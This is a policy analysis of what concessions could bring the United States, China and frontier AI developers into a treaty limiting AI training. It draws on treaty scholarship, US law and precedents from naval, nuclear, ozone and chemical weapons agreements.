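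Researchers disagree about how often broadening an agreement's membership weakens its requirements. Downs and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether states had to choose between broad membership and strong requirements. Gilligan (2004) traced the trade-off to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If members can accept different duties, a reluctant state can join without weakening the others' duties. That works for climate change, since cutting a ton of carbon emissions in Germany helps whatever India does. It works badly for a limit on AI training, because a looser limit for the United States would allow more training in the country where an accident is most likely.

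Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked at more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on ratification. Negotiators may therefore not need to give up inspections to win members. However, the study covers only problems on which states managed to agree a treaty, and it counts every country equally, whereas an AI treaty needs two particular countries to join.

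Supporters of a modest start argue that shallow agreements sometimes deepen, and their best example is world trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began in the 1940s, a government accused of breaking the rules could block the ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced the GATT system in 1995, adopts rulings unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted its more demanding rules without this stronger enforcement. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that having many members discourages depth in a first trade agreement, but they expect no such effect in later ones.

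This process took almost fifty years, and it can go backwards. In 2019 the United States disabled the organisation's appeals body by blocking new appointments. Arms control did deepen sooner, when a 1991 treaty cut American and Soviet long-range launchers and bombers by about 30%. But Downs and colleagues are reluctant to give such agreements much credit, because the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time.

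A modest AI treaty has a better chance of becoming stricter over time if it includes inspections from the start. In Harstad's model, members can agree to deeper cuts when they are more likely to catch a cheat. If a treaty began with a generous limit and good inspectors, its members could tighten the limit after a frightening incident. Starting with a strict limit but no inspectors would give neither leader much reason to trust the other.

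### Concessions that leave the safety rule alone

These objections do not count equally against every concession. Some concessions change what the leaders may build or how anyone would catch them cheating, while others only change who pays:

| Concession to a leader | Effect on the training limit | Effect on inspection and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for closed clusters, with a baseline date | None | None |
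| Lower tariffs | None | None |
| Permanent council seat without a veto | None | None |
| Veto over inspections | None on paper | Lets the leader shield its own sites |
| Advanced chips | None on paper | Gives the leader more compute if it cheats or leaves |
| Licence for one joint project | Removes it at one site | Little, if inspectors can enter the site |
| Military exemption | Removes it for armed forces | Closes military sites to inspectors |
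| Higher limit for everyone | Weakens it everywhere | None |

The concessions in the first three rows avoid the licensed-builder problem. Cash without a believable baseline date can still encourage a build-up, and a permanent seat can cause resentment, but negotiators can deal with both problems by changing the terms. Changing the terms cannot make a military exemption harmless, because the leader wants it to keep doing what the treaty forbids.

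Some evidence suggests that states respond to harmless concessions. Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties offering financial or technical assistance attracted substantially more members. But most of that help was for poorer countries, and the United States would need far larger sums. Cash and tariff cuts also cost the other governments money immediately, and their voters will notice. Those governments lose nothing from an exemption until something goes wrong, so tired negotiators may well offer that instead.

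## Whether the developers must be won over separately from their governments

A payment or exemption that satisfied the US government might not satisfy the companies that own and run most American frontier compute. If those companies could stop the government from joining a treaty, or make the treaty fail afterwards, they would need concessions too.

Companies have no legal veto over treaties. Only states and some international organisations can join a treaty, and each state then makes the people and firms under its authority comply. For example, the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention requires every member to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, so American prosecutors can charge an American company for a bribe it paid abroad. Congress could likewise write a training limit into federal law that applies to American developers abroad, so a developer that moved a large training run to the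 Gulf would still be breaking the law.

The Chinese government has even more power over its companies. In November 2020 its regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest initial public offering to date, two days before trading was due to start. The dispute over whether companies could veto an agreement is therefore mainly about American developers.

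### How companies could block a treaty they cannot sign

Governments need information from developers to write or enforce a treaty. Officials setting a training limit would have to ask how much compute the next models will use, and how a company might disguise one large run as several small ones. The companies can answer these questions best, but they could exaggerate the cost of any rule they disliked.

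They also spend heavily on politics, though not all on the same side. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports such rules. Political spending has limited effect when voters have made up their minds, and four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development, according to Wiblin.

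Investment gives the industry another kind of influence. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computing equipment and software, about 4% of the American economy, accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates what a training limit would cost the economy, because much of the equipment is imported and developers would still need computers to serve their customers. But a president worried about a recession might rely on it anyway. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially for stock market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Once pension funds hold their shares, far more voters would lose money if a training limit lowered share prices.

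The government also relies on the models for its own work, though developers can depend on the government too. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* explains that the label stopped contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their military work. The Pentagon could do this because other developers sell similar models. A single company therefore has much less of a veto than the whole industry acting together.

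Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) gives political scientists a standard way to describe how such groups affect a treaty. It treats international negotiation as two games that a government plays at once, one against the other government and one at home. Putnam calls the set of deals that domestic politics would approve a country's "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

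Suppose China would sign a treaty only if it cut the compute that American companies use for frontier training by at least 50%, and the US president would accept a cut of up to 70%. On their own, the two governments could agree on any cut between 50% and 70%. But a formal treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. If the last few votes belong to senators who follow the developers, and the developers would accept a cut of no more than 40%, no deal is possible. If Washington then offers the developers something that raises their limit to 55%, a treaty with a cut of 50% to 55% becomes possible.

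The offer in this example comes from the developers' own government and only has to be large enough to win the last few votes. In a real case described by Putnam, President Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects, among other inducements, to help pass the treaties that gave Panama control of its canal.

A narrow win-set can also help a negotiator. The president could truthfully tell Beijing that the Senate will not pass anything above 55%, and so avoid deeper cuts. Washington therefore has a reason to exaggerate how stubborn its developers are, and other countries have reason to be sceptical if it asks them to help pay the developers off.

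After the November 2026 elections the Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes if all 100 senators voted. The developers could influence some of those votes. But no treaty will reach the Senate unless the president wants one. Wiblin notes that Congress would also need 67 senators and 290 representatives to pass an AI law over his veto. In 2026 the president was a bigger obstacle to binding rules than several of the developers.

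### What the developers did when Washington asked

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but obeyed it. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, although some American organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier.

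The US government used its export-control powers, which cover giving controlled technology to foreigners in the United States as well as sending it abroad. This was the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government did not need Congress to act, and it paid Anthropic nothing.

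Anthropic's influence was clearer in the dispute over the evidence. In issuing the order, officials relied on researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, who reported that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. It added that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release.

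To get the order lifted, Anthropic added a safeguard against the technique in the report. It also agreed to work with the government on procedures for future models and to report malicious activity, according to iTnews. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. So the company made the concessions in this case.

The case is only partial evidence about a treaty. The government kept two models from customers for less than three weeks, while Anthropic continued to sell its others, and the order did not limit its training. An indefinite limit on training would cost developers far more, and it would affect all the leading ones at once, which might unite them against it. Developers did comply with milder demands that had no legal force. OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though it said it did not believe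 such a process "should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most*).

In late September the White House asked developers to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them before release. The administration reasoned that the United States should check the models first because the companies are American, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Citing Politico, the article says the companies did not object. Anthropic stopped the institute from reviewing Mythos 5.1.

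LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Washington had reversed its request by 11 October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. Britain had a working relationship with the developers, but it regained access only by persuading their government. The companies had little to lose by complying in this case, since nobody was asking them to give up a product. Still, the episode suggests that a foreign government that wants inspectors in American data centres should start with Washington. Developers do make commitments to other governments when Washington does not intervene, as several did under the EU's code of practice and the Paris Call.

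### Who enforces the White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives, representing Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. News reports call it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

The text is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). As quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, it commits each company to four layers of control:

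- It will monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
- A committee of independent directors will oversee the other three.

The accord does not limit training, and each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law one day.

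No agency is responsible for enforcing the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one, but it would have much more trouble acting against a company that hired a friendly auditor.

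The accord's weakness may not mean that the developers have a veto, because the president did not want binding rules either. The developers took part in the talks, and according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms were to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". But the president had called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, and at least two signatories had publicly asked for stricter rules than they got. Ten days after the accord, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

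The large developers have better access to officials than anyone else, and a company that helps write a rule in private can weaken it without having to oppose it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the large developers discussed rules for frontier models at the White House in August, and that the administration kept the resulting framework private, which annoyed smaller developers. A coalition including the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in drafting laws (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

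### Rules for everyone and favours for a few

Like the two leading states in the earlier example, a developer may refuse to slow down alone but be glad to slow down if its rivals must do the same. When such a developer asks for a rule that binds everyone, it is asking for assurance, and the other parties give up nothing extra by agreeing because they want the same rule from the treaty.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made several such requests. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed that companies slow development until safety research could catch up. His first step was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees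 have, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and the other two were coordination within the industry and then cooperation between countries. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported.

Critics see self-interest in the proposals of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that a licensing agency would create queues and handicap the United States against China (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug approval process that brand-name companies design to be so costly that it keeps cheaper generics off the market.

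The critics have a point that tests with a fixed cost burden small developers more. A $20 million test would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to the cost of a $50 million run. A law could avoid this by requiring tests only above a high compute threshold. A limit on the largest training runs falls hardest on the companies asking for it, so it is harder to explain as an attack on small rivals. Even so, it could protect today's leaders from newcomers that wanted to grow beyond the limit.

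Supporting a rule in principle is also easier than accepting it when it applies. The June order came two days after Axios reported Amodei's call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to have this power, but under a law with a "transparent, fair, clear" process, which it said the order lacked. That is a reasonable objection to an unexplained letter, but a developer could make the same objection to almost any pause under a treaty, since the evidence of danger will rarely be beyond dispute.

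The companies want different things. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse it. According to Clubic, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, called the fears a "distraction" and said developers should answer for any damage their agents cause.

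The companies are also divided internally. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. One Google researcher who signed thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

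These divisions weaken the developers' ability to block a treaty. A president who wanted one could tell doubtful senators that some of the biggest AI companies supported binding rules, and would have to win over or defeat only the others. Nvidia might be the hardest to satisfy, because a limit on training threatens its sales, and applying the limit equally to all its customers would not make up for the sales it lost.

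### What the developers could be offered

Developers have also asked for favours beyond equal rules, most prominently permission to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to produce less. Amodei asked for a waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

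Lawyers disagree about whether developers need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful cooperation. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe helps competition and is already lawful. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge replies that the law looks first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its motive, so the developers created a legal problem for themselves by talking about slowing down.

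Officials have shown little enthusiasm for the idea. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes current and former enforcers who think existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. They usually point to a 2014 policy statement that allowed companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. But sharing a warning about a flaw is very different from agreeing when to release the next model, and Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may do the latter.

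The public would see slower progress in useful products and perhaps higher prices, and newcomers would have less chance to catch up. Rivals that meet to discuss safety could also agree to do less safety work. The European Commission fined German carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to go beyond what the law required. Congress could reduce these risks by having officials attend the meetings and giving the exemption an expiry date.

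A binding treaty would remove most of the need for this antitrust exemption. A developer that stops a training run because federal law forbids it is not conspiring with its competitors, and American courts allow competitors to lobby together for such a law. The exemption would matter mainly for letting developers slow down together before a treaty was ready.

Limits on liability would last longer. A law could cap the damages a developer owes, or protect it from lawsuits altogether, if its model passed the required tests. An Illinois bill in 2026 would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The nuclear industry has had a liability cap since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also makes operators buy insurance and contribute to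 a shared fund, so victims can expect at least some compensation.

A cap on liability weakens a developer's reason to take care. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a precaution costing $300 million would halve that chance. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, the precaution would save it $500 million on average and would be worth taking. With a cap of $10 billion, the precaution would save it only $50 million. The victims would bear the rest of the loss, and many of them might live in countries that had no say in the cap.

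Developers would also like a single federal rule in place of different state laws, which Congress has the power to override. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to free companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. The administration's 2026 proposal would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to the unreviewed summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

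How much the public would lose from this offer depends on what replaces the state laws. A strict federal law that enforces a treaty could protect people better and save the companies some paperwork. The September accord would instead replace binding duties in California with a promise. California's rules are modest, but they matter because they are among the few enforceable American rules on frontier AI while the president opposes a federal law. Wiblin wants California to go further until Congress can act. Pre-emption is therefore a small concession if it takes effect together with the treaty, and a large one if the companies get it first.

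Public contracts could also make up for some lost business. A government might promise to buy computing time for medical research from companies that could no longer use it for frontier training. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Developers already compete for such contracts, and nobody has had to offer them in exchange for accepting regulation. Contracts of that size would not win developers over, since a single leading training run probably costs several times as much. Much larger contracts would cost taxpayers more and make the government more dependent on the companies it is meant to restrain.

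The most direct offer is to pay developers for data centres that a treaty leaves without a use. The closest any developer has come to asking for this was in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" for borrowing to buy chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres.

A fair payment would be much smaller than the cost of building the clusters, because most chips that can train a model can also run one for customers. If a $20 billion cluster would still be worth $14 billion for running models, its owner would lose $6 billion. The developer often doesn't own the cluster, so payments to owners would go largely to companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, while OpenAI and Anthropic might still owe them rent under long contracts. Negotiators would have to decide which of these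 companies to compensate, and would again need a past baseline date.

### When American law would require compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts apply this strictly when the government seizes something and much less strictly when it restricts how an owner may use it. For a data centre, the difference would be roughly as follows:

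| What the government does | Is compensation due? | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| Seizes the chips | Yes | *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) |
| Bans frontier training but allows other uses | Rarely | *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) |
| Leaves land with no economic use at all | Usually | *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) |
| Reveals trade secrets it had promised to protect | Often | *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) |
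| Breaks a contract with the company | Usually, as damages | *United States v. Winstar* (1996) |

A training limit would normally come under the second row. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government has taken. Developers could point to the large sums they invested while training was legal. The government could answer that the clusters still earn money from other work, and that companies whose own executives warn of catastrophe should have expected regulation. Chips also get less protection than land, because the court said in *Lucas* that owners of movable goods should know that a new rule might make those goods worthless.

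The Supreme Court had reached a similar result in 1887. When Kansas banned alcohol, the value of Peter Mugler's brewery fell from $10,000 to no more than $2,500. The court ruled that the state owed him nothing because it had not taken the brewery, only stopped him from using it in a way that the legislature considered harmful.

A case about nuclear fuel is a closer parallel to AI. In 1977, President Carter halted commercial reprocessing of used reactor fuel because he feared it would help other countries build nuclear bombs. Allied-General Nuclear Services had nearly finished a plant in South Carolina to extract plutonium from such fuel. The company sued for compensation and lost in 1988, when an appeals court held that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers public safety.

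Inspection could cost Washington more in compensation than the training limit. If foreign inspectors learned how a developer trains its models, after the government had promised to keep that information secret, the developer could claim that Washington had taken its trade secrets. Instruments that measure how much compute a cluster is using without revealing the model would avoid much of that risk. Washington could probably refuse to pay for the training limit and win in court, so compensation for the limit would be a way to buy support in the Senate. Washington could wait to see how many votes it was short before making an offer.

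## What earlier treaties gave to the parties they could not do without

In seven well-known agreements since 1922, negotiators needed reluctant states or industries to take part and offered them votes, money, exemptions or a promise not to build naval bases. Most of them joined, though Japan later left. The United States twice stayed out even after getting much of what it had asked for.

### Battleships and unfortified islands

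After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. A limit on battleships would fail if any of them refused it. The United States would have fared best without a deal, because it had the money and the shipyards to build the largest fleet in the world. Yet when the Washington Naval Conference opened in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, finished or under construction, if the others made similar cuts.

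Five countries signed the resulting treaty, whose text appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of these ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The United States received no payment for giving up its chance to outbuild everyone, but it saved money and its rivals accepted limits too.

Japan wanted its navy to have 70% of the American tonnage, and Hughes offered 60%. Japan accepted 60% once the United States and Britain had agreed to keep the "status quo" in fortifications and naval bases on many of their Pacific islands (treaty text, National Library of New Zealand). The freeze covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong but not Hawaii or Singapore. A fleet fights badly far from its bases, so Japan could defend its own waters with fewer ships than the Americans had. The history site Weapons and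 Warfare concludes that the freeze made Japan the dominant military power in the region.

Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

Japan had its own reasons to sign. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for 60% if it got the freeze. Negotiators rarely learn so exactly what a pivotal party needs, and without the telegrams Hughes might have conceded more.

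The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the race in battleships for 14 years. Some of the competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. Many Japanese officers resented from the start the ratio that kept Japan's battleship fleet smaller than those of Britain and the United States, and they gained influence as the army and navy came to dominate politics in the 1930s. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone at the end of 1936.

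The islands were still poorly defended when Japan attacked them in 1941, and Guam fell within hours of the main landing. Critics have blamed the treaty's freeze on fortifications, but in 1939, when the treaty no longer applied, the House of Representatives refused to pay even for harbour works on Guam. The United States gave up little by promising not to build fortresses, since Congress probably would not have paid for them, but Japan valued the promise highly.

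### Nuclear weapons for five states

The clearest precedent for giving leading states a privilege is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it, according to the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, did not have to accept inspectors and could each veto any amendment. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified.

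Every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons and open its civil nuclear plants to inspectors. In return, the treaty promised these members talks on disarmament and help with nuclear energy. It also promised them cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, but nobody ever supplied any.

The three states named in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty all joined, and it took effect in 1970. France and China were offered the same privileges but stayed out until 1992, so the privileges alone were not enough to persuade them. The privileges were also compatible with the treaty's main aim of stopping more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The superpowers gave up little besides the right to hand nuclear weapons to their allies. An AI treaty on this model could keep new countries from training frontier models, but the United States and China could keep racing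 each other.

Many other countries could have built a bomb, and the treaty would have failed if enough of them had. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models what it took to win them over. In his model, a state joins only if it receives a payment of at least

a = z − c − d

where z is what it would lose to a rival by going without nuclear weapons, c is the cost of building them and d is the penalty for refusing to join. A state with z = 50, c = 20 and d = 10 needs a payment of 20. If the penalty doubles to 20, a payment of 10 is enough. Each unit of penalty replaces a unit of payment, as in the joining condition for AI, although in Verdier's model making threats and carrying them out also costs the superpowers something.

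The model also explains why the superpowers made side deals. Suppose three states need payments of 0, 10 and 50. A treaty that gives all three the same terms has to offer each of them 50, or 150 in total, while separate deals would cost 60. The superpowers could save more by leaving out the third state and penalising it.

Verdier finds that the superpowers dealt with states in different ways under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mexico and Peru joined on the treaty's terms alone. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb, but dropped the plan after the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there and promised to keep its troops in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The superpowers could tolerate a few such absences, but an AI training limit could not work without the two states that would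 be hardest to win over.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the nonproliferation treaty depended on a bargain with most states and on coercion of the rest. The superpowers had to work together to force some states to comply, which was practical only because most others complied willingly. They tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or broke the rules, and concluded that the treaty greatly reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found. If they are right, the treaty's success owes more to threats, and less to the offer of civil nuclear help, than it is usually given credit for.

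Scholars disagree about why the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's account, France and China had become more troublesome allies after getting the bomb, and neither superpower wanted that to happen with other allies. Cooperation also let them share the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other's restraint, as Julia Macdonald explains in a set of reviews by Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*. In the same set, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that this explanation is too narrow. He thinks the growth of the Soviet arsenal forced the superpowers to stabilise Europe, because each could now destroy the other, and that Moscow worried mainly about a nuclear-armed West Germany. If Nuti is right, Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to cooperate on AI unless they also wanted calmer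 relations in general.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s. But the five privileged states have not disarmed, which has strained the treaty. In May 2026, its members failed to agree on a final text at a third consecutive review conference (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The Quincy Institute brief *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power rivalry is eroding the cooperation that sustained the system.

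### Paying China and India to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply and had fought regulation for years. In 1986 it accepted international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

DuPont changed its position on regulating CFCs without needing to be paid. It expected the United States to regulate them anyway and wanted its foreign rivals to face the same rules. It could also make substitutes, which cost several times as much and would sell badly while CFCs were legal. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic would also gain from equal rules, but frontier models are most of their business, and they have no substitute to sell.

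The US government did not need a payment either. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The benefits were so much larger than the cost that the United States would have gained even by acting alone. This is the best historical support for the view that a shared danger can be enough to secure agreement without concessions, although scientists could measure this danger and industry could replace the product responsible.

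China and India were harder to win over. They used little of the gases in 1987, but they planned to build many more refrigerators, and their factories could have offset much of the reduction elsewhere. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* lists both among the 42 non-member states present at the London meeting in June 1990.

At that meeting the members agreed to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the fund would have up to $240 million in its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States. The last $80 million depended on more countries joining, chiefly China and India. Developing countries could also wait ten years longer than rich ones before making cuts. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

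The Multilateral Fund's listed budget grew from $160 million for 1991–93 to $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. In 2013 the fund committed up to $385 million to China alone, to end production of a later group of ozone-destroying gases (IISD 2013). These sums were small by AI standards. The fund's first budget was less than 1% of what a leading AI cluster may cost in 2028.

Payment was slow at first. *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reported that by mid-1995 India had received little more than $10 million of the roughly $2 billion it had hoped for. India stayed in the agreement despite the shortfall, and even though other members were considering a ban on its exports of the gases to developing countries.

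The protocol also penalised outsiders. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later restricted trade in products containing CFCs, so a Chinese refrigerator maker could have lost its export markets. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions were essential to getting nearly every country to join. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) instead emphasises the fund and the transfer of replacement technology.

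China and India had known about the trade restrictions since 1987 and joined only after the members created the fund, which suggests that the money mattered. But the restrictions also began to take effect in 1990, so the timing does not settle whether the money or the restrictions persuaded them. Neither country would probably have joined so soon without both.

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is recovering. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The scientists detected this violation by sampling the air, but a secret training run would leave no such trace.

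### A chemical weapons ban that began without waiting

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed the United States and Russia because they had by far the largest stockpiles, but neither could block it from taking effect. It would take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. Members would then begin to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that had not joined.

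American chemical companies therefore had a strong reason to want the United States to join the treaty. Their main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out. The association represented 193 companies with more than 90% of American capacity to produce basic chemicals, and it had supported the treaty for over a decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

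The companies had also helped shape the rules. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* says they supported the treaty because they had been closely involved in negotiating it, to protect American business interests. They helped test the inspections at their own plants, and the treaty protects the trade secrets that inspectors see. The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the treaty, suggested in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the companies backed it in the hope of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran.

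The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, a few days before it took effect, according to the Stimson Center. To get those votes, President Clinton had agreed to reorganise the government's foreign policy agencies, as Senator Jesse Helms wanted, and had accepted 28 conditions. One forbids inspectors to send chemical samples abroad for analysis. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The United States gave itself these exemptions without the agreement of the other members.

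Russia joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 1997 but could not afford to destroy its stockpile. Other countries helped to pay, and the United States spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant at Shchuchye. Russia declared that it had finished destroying its stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023. The ban has not prevented every attack. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Britain blames Russia for poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

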